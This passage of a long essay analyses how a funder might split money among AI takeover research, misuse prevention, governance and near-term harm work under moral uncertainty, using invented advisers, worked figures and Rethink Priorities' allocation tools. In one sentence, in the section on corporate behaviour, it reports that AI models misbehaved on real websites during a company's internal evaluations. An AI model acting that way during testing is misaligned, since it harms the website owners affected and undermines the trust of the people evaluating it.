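- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Ruth, Omar and Joan could all support this list, partly because it leaves hard choices for later, such as what should happen if the experts find a model unsafe. This omission is serious because Britain's AI Security Institute has warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

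Negotiation can also delay action at home. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law. If advanced AI arrives in 2027, a domestic reporting duty delayed until the G20 agrees may come too late. Britain doesn't need other countries' consent to introduce one.

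### Directions that many value systems might endorse

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, propose a way to find policies with wide support without first settling which ethical view is right. They start from each person's present priorities and ask how the arrival of superintelligence should change them. They compare the result to a vector field, because people who start with different priorities may have reason to shift them in the same direction.

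If X is the emphasis someone now gives to a goal, and Y stands for the special circumstances of superintelligence, the new emphasis is

*f_Y(X)*

In the simplest case, f adds the same amount for everyone. Suppose one person gives economic equality a weight of 2 and another gives it 8, and both have reason to add 3. Their weights become 5 and 11, so they still disagree, but both want policy to move towards more equality. The method would be useless if f followed no pattern, because every ideology would then need its own answer. Bostrom and his co-authors think there are patterns, and derive twelve recommendations from them.

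One recommendation is "conditional stabilization". If the world is heading for a catastrophe that only drastic measures can prevent, someone should be able to take those measures in time. Those measures might be a world government, intensive global surveillance or strict suppression of dangerous knowledge.

Suppose such a power has a 1% chance of saving humanity from extinction, and some chance of letting its holder set up a permanent dictatorship. If a dictatorship would cost people now alive a fifth of their welfare, Omar should accept up to a 5% chance of one. If it would also destroy 90% of the value of the long-term future, Ruth should accept only about a 1.1% chance. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering might accept no chance at all, unless the catastrophe would itself cause terrible suffering. The arrows therefore point in different directions whenever the chance of dictatorship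 is between these limits.

Making surveillance conditional on an emergency doesn't solve this, because the system has to exist before the emergency, and the people who run it will have a lot of influence over what counts as one.

Another recommendation, "continuity", is for a transition that avoids two kinds of upheaval: concentration, in which wealth and power end up in fewer hands, and permutation, in which they end up in different hands.

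The case against concentrating power holds up well. Bostrom and colleagues point out that most people would rather have power over their own life for certain than a 10% chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90% chance of no power at all. Both options give power over one life on average. Omar doesn't want to live under a dictator, and Ruth doesn't want one person's mistakes to last forever. Joan has reason to fear for people who already have little power, and people with suffering-focused views have reason to fear a cruel ruler.

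The case against permutation is weaker. If everyone swapped places at random, poor people would gain on average and the rich would lose. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people who want to help the poor would usually rather reduce inequality than have a few poor people swap places with the rich. That is true, but Joan could still object to a policy that protects the present order. So could anyone who gives moral weight to animals, since the present order includes factory farming.

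It also makes sense to act against concentration soon because nobody yet knows which company or country will build superintelligence. Each therefore has a selfish reason to agree to share the gains, as insurance against losing. Once one has won, it will no longer have that reason. Even a generous promise might be cheap to keep. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that a basic income of $40,000 for everyone on Earth would take only 5% of world GDP if the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size.

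The vector field gives the funder a direction, such as spreading power more widely than it otherwise would be, but no information about cost. The funder therefore can't use it to decide whether the next $10 million should go to spreading power or to vaccines.

### Has any measure changed what companies do?

Some evidence suggests that scrutiny changes behaviour quickly. Anthropic took two steps that no law required. After Politico published the company's draft bill on 16 October, Anthropic promised within days to rewrite the part that overrides state laws. It also suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after its own investigation found that models had misbehaved on real websites.

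There is less evidence that the laws themselves work. More than 180 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on labelling AI-generated content, and OpenAI has extended its watermarks to audio. This shows that companies are preparing to comply, but not that fewer people fall for deepfakes. The frontier laws are too new, and catastrophes too rare, for anyone to show that these laws have prevented one.

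The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to the restricted chips. If that is right, chip controls could affect the pace of development more than any reporting rule, but they wouldn't necessarily make AI safer.

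With so little evidence, the funder has to guess how much a law would achieve. Suppose a $10 million campaign raises the chance of a strong testing law by one percentage point. For Omar, the table compares this campaign with spending the same sum on health charities or on takeover research under the optimistic 2022 assumption.

| Cut in extinction risk if the law passes (percentage points) | Value compared with health charities | Value compared with takeover research |
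|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 times | 3 times |
| 0.01 | 2 times | 0.3 times |
| 0.001 | 0.2 times | 0.03 times |

The last column is the same for Ruth, because the campaign and the research reduce the same risk. So whether governance beats research is mostly a factual question for the two of them, unless the law also makes dictatorship more or less likely. Joan would rank the campaign higher if the law covered present harms too.

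A campaign can also produce the wrong law. If it were half as likely to produce a weak national law as a strong one, and the weak law raised the risk by as much as the strong one lowered it, every figure in the table would fall by half. The funder also couldn't expect a hundred such campaigns to do a hundred times as much good, since they would all be lobbying the same few hundred legislators.

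## What happens to the order when the views are combined?

A funder who can only guess what a law will achieve must still choose between campaigning for one and spending the money on something else. Ruth, Omar and Joan would choose differently, and the funder may not know which of them is right about ethics. The example below, in which every input is made up, scores all four kinds of work on each adviser's view, then combines the scores using different rules.

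### Four programmes, scored for people alive now

In a world of 8.2 billion people, $1 billion buys any one of these programmes.

- Misuse prevention lowers the chance of a pandemic that kills 410 million people by 0.05 percentage points, and the chance of extinction by 0.001 points.
- Takeover research lowers the chance of an AI takeover, which would kill half of humanity, by 0.01 points.
- Governance lowers the chance of a takeover by 0.004 points, of the pandemic by 0.02 points, and of a permanent seizure of power by a small group of people by 0.01 points. It also saves 5,000 lives in year 2.
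- Near-term harm reduction saves 50,000 lives in year 2.

For Omar, a programme is worth the number of living people it saves in expectation:

*misuse prevention: 0.0005 × 410 million + 0.00001 × 8.2 billion = 205,000 + 82,000 = 287,000*

*takeover research: 0.0001 × 4.1 billion = 410,000*

*governance: 0.00004 × 4.1 billion + 0.0002 × 410 million + 5,000 = 164,000 + 82,000 + 5,000 = 251,000*

*near-term harm reduction: 50,000*

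The seizure of power adds nothing to the score for governance because it kills nobody. If everyone alive lost a fifth of their welfare to it, and Omar counted each person's loss as a fifth of a life, the score for governance would rise to 415,000 and narrowly pass the score for takeover research. But survivors of a takeover would probably lose their freedom too. If they also lost a fifth of their welfare, takeover research would lead again, by 492,000 to 448,000.

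Omar doesn't discount, but someone else who cares only about living people might. At 7% a year, a life saved in year 2 has a weight of 0.87, one saved in year 5 has 0.71, and one in year 30 has 0.13.

| | No discounting | 7%, catastrophes in year 5 | 7%, catastrophes in year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover research | 410,000 | 292,000 | 54,000 |
| Misuse prevention | 287,000 | 205,000 | 38,000 |
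| Governance | 251,000 | 180,000 | 37,000 |
| Near-term harm reduction | 50,000 | 44,000 | 44,000 |

The order stays the same if the catastrophes would come in year 5. If they would come in year 30, near-term work moves up to second place, and it would be first at any discount rate above 7.8%. At 1.5%, the discount rate Britain uses for lives, the original order holds in both cases.

Doubts about how effective research is can change the order more than discounting does. If takeover research is a tenth as effective as the example assumes, it saves 41,000 people and falls from first place to last, just behind near-term work. The published assumptions about what $1 billion can achieve differ by far more than a factor of ten.

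### The same programmes when the future counts

Ruth multiplies each change in probability by the share of the future's value that the event would destroy. Extinction destroys all of it. Suppose a takeover destroys half and a permanent seizure of power destroys 30%. In percentage points of the future's value, the programmes are worth

*misuse prevention: 0.001 × 100% = 0.001*

*takeover research: 0.01 × 50% = 0.005*

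*governance: 0.004 × 50% + 0.01 × 30% = 0.002 + 0.003 = 0.005*

Takeover research and governance tie. The pandemic and the lives saved in year 2 hardly matter on this scale, so near-term work scores close to zero.

If the AIs would run the future nearly as well as humans, so that a takeover destroys only 5% of its value, takeover research is worth 0.0005 points and governance 0.0032. Governance leads, and takeover research drops to third place, behind misuse prevention. With these inputs, governance ranks above takeover research whenever a takeover would destroy less than half of the future's value, and misuse prevention also ranks above takeover research when the loss is less than 10%.

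Joan counts only people alive now, but gives a life saved from a present harm 20 times the weight of one saved from a possible catastrophe. On her view, near-term work scores 1 million and governance 346,000. She would rank near-term work first at any weight above 8.2. The next table compares the three views, with Ruth's scores converted into lives by assuming a future with 100 trillion people.

| | Joan | Omar | Ruth |
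|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse prevention | 287,000 | 287,000 | 1 billion |
| Takeover research | 410,000 | 410,000 | 5 billion |
| Governance | 346,000 | 251,000 | 5 billion |
| Near-term harm reduction | 1 million | 50,000 | 50,000 |

### Weighting each view by its credence

Suppose the funder has a credence, or degree of belief, of 40% in Joan's view, 35% in Omar's and 25% in Ruth's. The best-known rule treats this like uncertainty about facts. It multiplies each view's score by the credence in that view, adds up the results and picks the highest total, which philosophers call expected choiceworthiness. For takeover research the total is

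*0.40 × 410,000 + 0.35 × 410,000 + 0.25 × 5 billion ≈ 1.2503 billion*

Takeover research comes first, but only because Joan's and Omar's views break a tie in Ruth's ranking. Governance gets 1.2502 billion, misuse prevention 250 million and near-term work 430,000. Ruth's view determines the rest of the order, even though the funder believes it least.

It could do so with far less support. If the funder were almost certain that Joan was right and gave the remaining credence to Ruth's view, takeover research would beat near-term work once that remainder passed about one in 8,500. With the largest future that Greaves and MacAskill consider, 10^45 lives, a credence of one in 10^34 would be enough.

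Philosophers call this problem fanaticism. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a firefighting robot that has time to enter only one of two rooms. One person has collapsed in the right room, and there is a 50% chance that four residents are still in the left room. Utilitarianism favours the left room, where the robot would save two people in expectation. A version of deontology, an ethics of duties, favours the right room, where the person is certain to be in danger, and treats leaving that person as a grave wrong.

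| | Utilitarianism (99% credence) | Deontology (1% credence) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

The robot goes right, against the theory to which it gives 99% credence, because the other theory's numbers are bigger. Szabo and colleagues prove that no rule is more vulnerable to this problem than weighting by credence.

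One possible fix is to divide each score by the best score on that view. Takeover research then gets 0.76, governance 0.60, near-term work 0.44 and misuse prevention 0.41. This gives Joan and Omar real influence, but Ruth can object that it ignores the most important part of her view, that far more is at stake than Omar thinks. Szabo and colleagues likewise say that such differences in scale can't simply be normalised away. *Moral Uncertainty*, a book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, discusses statistical ways to put theories on one scale, and the use of voting when that seems impossible.

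Szabo and colleagues prefer a different repair, which is to pick the programme with the highest median score. To find the median, we line up the views from lowest to highest score and take the score at which we have covered half of the credence. For near-term work, Omar and Ruth both give 50,000 and together have 60% of the credence, so the median is 50,000. Takeover research has the highest median, at 410,000. Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule isn't fanatical at all, but it can ignore how high the stakes are. If 49% of the funder's credence went to a view on which a programme would cause a disaster, the median would be the same whether that disaster killed a thousand people or everyone.

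Every rule may have such faults. *There is no such thing as expected moral choice worthiness* (2023) argues that, on very modest assumptions about what a moral theory is, expected choiceworthiness isn't defined, and that any theory of how to act under moral uncertainty gives pathological results in some cases. If so, a bad case isn't enough to reject a rule, and the funder has to ask how bad the case is and how likely it is to come up.

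### Following the likeliest view, voting and splitting the money

A simpler rule is to follow the view with the highest credence. Joan's view has the highest, so near-term work gets the whole $1 billion even though 60% of the funder's credence is in views that rank it last. The result also depends on how we count views. Some of the 40% credence in Joan's view might come from the idea that injustice matters more than bad luck, and some from the idea that identifiable victims come first. If we count these as two views with 20% each, Omar's view has the highest credence and all the money goes to takeover research, although the funder's beliefs haven't changed.

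A moral parliament avoids giving one view everything. The funder imagines 20 delegates, eight for Joan's view, seven for Omar's and five for Ruth's, and asks what they would decide. If they vote on the programmes two at a time, takeover research beats near-term work by 12 to 8, misuse prevention by 20 to 0 and governance by 15 to 0. Ruth's delegates abstain from the governance vote.

Other voting systems give less stable results. Suppose delegates approve every programme that is at least 50% as good as their favourite. Takeover research and governance then tie with 12 approvals each. If the threshold is 40% instead, takeover research wins with all 20, because Joan values it at 41% of her favourite.

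The Borda count, in which each programme gets a point for every programme ranked below it, also picks takeover research. But if someone adds four slightly worse copies of the near-term programme, and every delegate ranks them just below the original, the original wins even though nobody's opinion of it has changed. As with minimax regret, settling the list of programmes in advance guards against this.

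Delegates could also bargain, and the result would depend on what happens without a deal as well as on the scores. Nash bargaining, a rule from game theory, selects a deal that leaves each side better off than no deal and maximizes the product of their gains, counting larger delegations more. If the money goes unspent without a deal, about 99% of it goes to takeover research, because Joan gets something from that research while Omar and Ruth get little or nothing from near-term work. If each adviser could instead spend a share of the budget alone, Joan would already have $400 million for near-term work and no reason to accept less.

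If each view controls a separate budget, those shares are the final allocation. Joan spends $400 million on near-term work, and Omar spends $350 million on takeover research. Ruth has $250 million and no preference between takeover research and governance. If she spends it all on takeover research, that work gets $600 million in total. This assumes the programmes can shrink in proportion to their funding.

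The next table compares the rules under both of Ruth's assumptions about the future.

| Rule | If a takeover destroys half of the future's value | If it destroys 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting by credence, counting lives | Takeover research | Governance |
| Weighting by credence, using shares of the best | Takeover research | Governance |
| Likeliest view | Near-term work | Near-term work |
| Highest median | Takeover research | Takeover research |
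| Majority vote on each pair | Takeover research | Takeover research |
| Separate budgets | $600 million for takeover research, $400 million for near-term work | $400 million for near-term work, $350 million for takeover research, $250 million for governance |

Takeover research does well in the middle column because two advisers rank it first or joint first and the other ranks it second. In the last column, governance gets all, none or a quarter of the money, depending on the rule.

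The example also leaves out diminishing returns. Suppose spending a quarter as much on a programme achieves half as much. Someone certain that Omar is right should then give 53% of the money to takeover research, 26% to misuse prevention, 20% to governance and about 1% to near-term work. A funder can therefore have good reason to diversify even if they have no doubts about ethics.

Diminishing returns don't solve the problem of fanaticism, though. If the funder weights the three views by credence and counts lives, takeover research and governance each get about 49% of the $1 billion and misuse prevention gets 2%. Near-term work, which ranks first on the most likely view, gets about $60.

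### Can anyone tell whether the long-run effects are good?

Ruth's enormous scores assume that governance and takeover research will make the distant future better, but they may not. A law that stops a takeover might strengthen a government that becomes a tyranny two centuries later, and safer AI might spread a civilisation that treats other minds badly. If unintended effects like these could outweigh the intended ones, and we have no idea whether they would be good or bad on balance, we are clueless about whether the work does good overall.

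Ordinary uncertainty wouldn't trouble Ruth much. Suppose takeover research has a 51% chance of improving the long-run future and a 49% chance of making it worse by the same amount. Her score would fall to 2% of its original value, or 100 million lives, which is still 100 times the best score on Joan's view. The objection has to be that we have no reason to say 51% rather than 49%, which would make the estimate and any decision that depends on it arbitrary.

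One response is to set aside the effects we can't judge. Suppose Ruth counts only the next hundred years, with 10 billion lives, and keeps her other assumptions. Governance is then worth 587,000 lives, takeover research 500,000, misuse prevention 305,000 and near-term work 50,000. Weighting the three advisers by credence now gives 432,500 to takeover research and 430,000 to near-term work. Near-term work was irrelevant before but is now almost level with the leader, so the funder's attitude to cluelessness matters more here than most of the ethical disagreements.

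It isn't obvious that we should ignore these effects. Saving 50,000 people in year 2 also has unpredictable effects over thousands of years, since it changes who has children and who holds power. If we ignore everything beyond the first century for every programme, we base our choice on what is probably a tiny part of the consequences. The argument for doing so is that we can deliberately influence only the consequences within that century.

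The objection also seems stronger against particular reforms than against work to prevent extinction. Nobody can say how a law passed in 2027 will affect governments in the year 3000, but extinction would certainly leave no governments. It is unclear whether the future that extinction prevents would be good. People with suffering-focused views have serious doubts, while Ruth may think the evidence, though weak, favours a good future. She has less reason to be confident that a particular reform will keep its good effects.

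Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which explains the model behind its fund, separates cluelessness from what it calls wash-out, the chance that a project's effects fade or that the future is smaller than expected, leaving a smaller but still positive benefit. For both problems, each view in the model has a factor for each of six periods, ranging from 0, which leaves the period out, to 1, which counts it in full. The first period covers years 0 to 4, and the last starts at year 500.

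In the example, small corrections of this kind change little. If Ruth multiplied the value of everything after the first century by 0.01, takeover research would still be worth about 50 million lives to her. The factor would have to be around 0.0001 for the later centuries to count for no more than the first. Earlier work by Rethink Priorities estimated how uncertainty grows with time and found that this can justify giving less weight to longer-term estimates. But a funder who wants to stop the distant future from dominating has to cut its weight drastically or use a rule other than weighting by credence.

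### What the prioritisation tools recommend

Rethink Priorities has built two tools that apply such rules to real or realistic projects. Its Moral Parliament Tool describes each ethical view by who counts, how much future people matter, whether preventing harm matters more than creating good, what makes an outcome valuable, and how much risk is acceptable. Users choose the delegates and a voting or bargaining rule, and the tool divides money among 19 hypothetical projects.

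To test it, the researchers built a parliament based on a 2019 survey of the effective altruism community. Two-thirds of the delegates were utilitarians, and a quarter of those cared only about preventing suffering. The researchers chose nine projects, three each in global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risk.

| Rule | What the parliament funded |
|---|---|
| Likeliest view | Mainly catastrophic risks |
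| Weighting by credence | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mix, with surprisingly little for standard global health |
| Separate budgets or Nash bargaining | The widest mix |

Factual assumptions also mattered. One project, the Cassandra Fund, tries to raise public awareness of existential threats so that governments pass safety laws. With the default settings, it did poorly under weighting by credence, Nash bargaining and approval voting. When the researchers multiplied its potential benefits by ten, it won under the first two rules but still not under approval voting, which favors projects that score well under many views. Under a view that counts only living people, the project's score is the same however large the future is.

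Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, used the same tool to show that, with the same ethical and factual beliefs, 75% or more of the money could go to global health, animal welfare or catastrophic risk, depending on the rule. Adding one project, on less cruel pest control, substantially changed the result under the Borda count.

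Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, thinks the arguments for any particular rule are weak. Philosophers usually defend a view by showing that its rivals have counterintuitive implications, but people disagree about what is counterintuitive and how much it matters. Davis compares this to a decades-long dispute among ten theories of the origin of life that no experiment is likely to settle soon, where an outsider shouldn't be more than 50% confident in any one theory. Davis takes this as a reason to diversify, but leaves the full argument for that step to later work.

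The invented example shows less disagreement than Davis found, probably because all four programmes are about AI. Takeover research, misuse prevention and most governance help the same people by preventing similar disasters. The choice between shrimp and AI depends on whether shrimp matter at all, so a small change in the rule for combining views can move all the money. Davis's result is a better reason to doubt confident comparisons of AI safety with animal welfare than comparisons of takeover research with misuse prevention.

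The organisation uses its second tool to allocate money from the fund it launched in May 2026. The tool scores each recipient on every ethical view, allocates $2 million at a time, and lowers a recipient's score as its best opportunities run out. It repeats this under six rules and takes a weighted average of the results. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* explains that the organisation prefers bargaining rules because they stop one extreme view from determining how the whole budget is spent.

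Averaging the six rules in the example with equal weights would give takeover research $767 million and near-term work $233 million if a takeover destroys half of the future's value. If it destroys 5%, takeover research would get $392 million, governance $375 million and near-term work $233 million. Misuse prevention gets nothing in either case because no adviser ranks it first, though it would get some money if returns diminished. The averages depend on which rules the funder includes. A third version of weighting by credence would move more money to governance in the 5% case.

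The example leaves out some of the model's adjustments. Webster writes in *Cross-Cause Fund* that work outside AI safety counts for less under views that predict a near-term AI catastrophe, because the catastrophe might cut its benefits short. At a 5% chance of catastrophe, this would reduce the value of near-term work in the example from 50,000 lives to 47,500, which would not change the order. The model can also give less weight to a project's most extreme results. That could matter much more, because in an earlier version of the model by Rethink Priorities (2023), even fairly simple projects got much of their expected value from unlikely combinations of favourable assumptions.

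The fund doesn't put everything into AI safety, despite the potential scale of the problem. Rethink Priorities gives three reasons: many AI projects are speculative, people are suffering now, and even slight caution about risk or doubt about the far future favours a wider portfolio. Animal welfare gets a relatively large share because some projects help huge numbers of animals cheaply and have effects that are easier to observe. Rethink Priorities' researchers think attitudes to animals, risk and cluelessness matter at least as much as cost-effectiveness when dividing the money.

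These results need some caution. The first payout, just over $700,000, was far less than the $200 million the model assumes, so it didn't test how well the recipients can use large sums. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* warns that the split between AI, biological and nuclear risks is less reliable than the rest, because it depends on very uncertain estimates of each danger. A funder choosing between misuse prevention and takeover research would need that split most. The model also represents duty-based ethical theories only roughly, because it has to give every project a single score.

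When Rethink Priorities announced the fund, one commenter worried that its researchers had more background in animal welfare and catastrophic risk than in global health. Davis replied that the commenter had misidentified the main contributors and that anyone could inspect and challenge the assumptions. Publishing the assumptions does make bias easier to find, but researchers still have to choose among many defensible numbers, and outsiders rarely have time to check them all.

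### How a large foundation splits its money

Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, divides its money among ethical views without a formula. Its *Worldview Diversification* describes four broad "worldviews", which combine ethical beliefs with ideas about how to create change. One focuses on measurable gains in health and wellbeing, one on global catastrophes, one on scientific progress, and one on animals as well as people.

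The foundation mainly argues that these views may have no common scale. If animals matter even a little, work against factory farming can look far better than global health programmes, and if they don't matter, it is worthless. More evidence about the programmes won't settle this. The foundation therefore divides its money among the views according to how plausible each seems overall, and accepts that the result won't be best by any single standard. It concedes that philosophers dispute the claim that moral views can't be compared.

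The strongest argument against hedging is that a charity, unlike an investor, doesn't risk bankruptcy, so if one worldview offers much better opportunities, hedging saves fewer lives. Coefficient Giving replies that even a funder who could compare the views might want to divide a very large budget, because the best opportunities in each area run out. Dividing the money also lets it shift funding faster if its opinions change. It thinks smaller donors, or those who strongly favour one worldview, may reasonably concentrate on a single area. The hypothetical funder, with $1 billion to spend, has more reason to divide its money than most donors do.

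In practice, the foundation has been increasing its spending on several worldviews at once. The table lists its commitments to two areas of catastrophic risk, as reported in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and training for the field | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
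| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | More than $150 million so far |

The foundation gave AI between five and six times as much as biosecurity in both 2024 and 2025. Its spending also depends on how many good projects it can find and how many staff it has to assess them, so the ratio doesn't show that it thinks AI is five times as important. Anyone else who gives to AI safety now is adding to a much larger total than two years ago. If the best projects get money first, the larger total makes the pessimistic version of the example, in which research is ten times less effective, more plausible for the next donor.

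Concern about AI hasn't displaced global health funding. In July 2026 the foundation raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Coefficient Giving calls this a one-off surge and expects more money from other donors later. Short AI timelines are part of the reason. If advanced AI goes well and makes the world much richer, poor people may need less help from charity in future, so a donor with a fixed sum for global health should spend it sooner.

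The foundation's leaders don't fully agree about diversification. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, thinks GiveWell's safer and better-tested grants have some extra value because they balance the foundation's riskier ones. A colleague thinks comparing cost-effectiveness already captures that value. Within AI, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes a similar strategy of spreading bets and favouring work that looks good in many possible futures.

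The foundation funds health work that costs no more than about $100 per year of healthy life, which gives an outside check on the four programmes. If a typical victim of a catastrophe loses 32.5 years and a typical victim of a present harm loses 45, and differences in health are ignored, the programmes compare as follows.

| | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|
| Takeover research | $75 |
| Misuse prevention | $107 |
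| Governance | $122 |
| Near-term harm reduction | $444 |

Only takeover research meets the standard on Omar's view. If that research were more than a quarter less effective than the example assumes, none of the four would meet the standard, and Omar should give the $1 billion to health charities.
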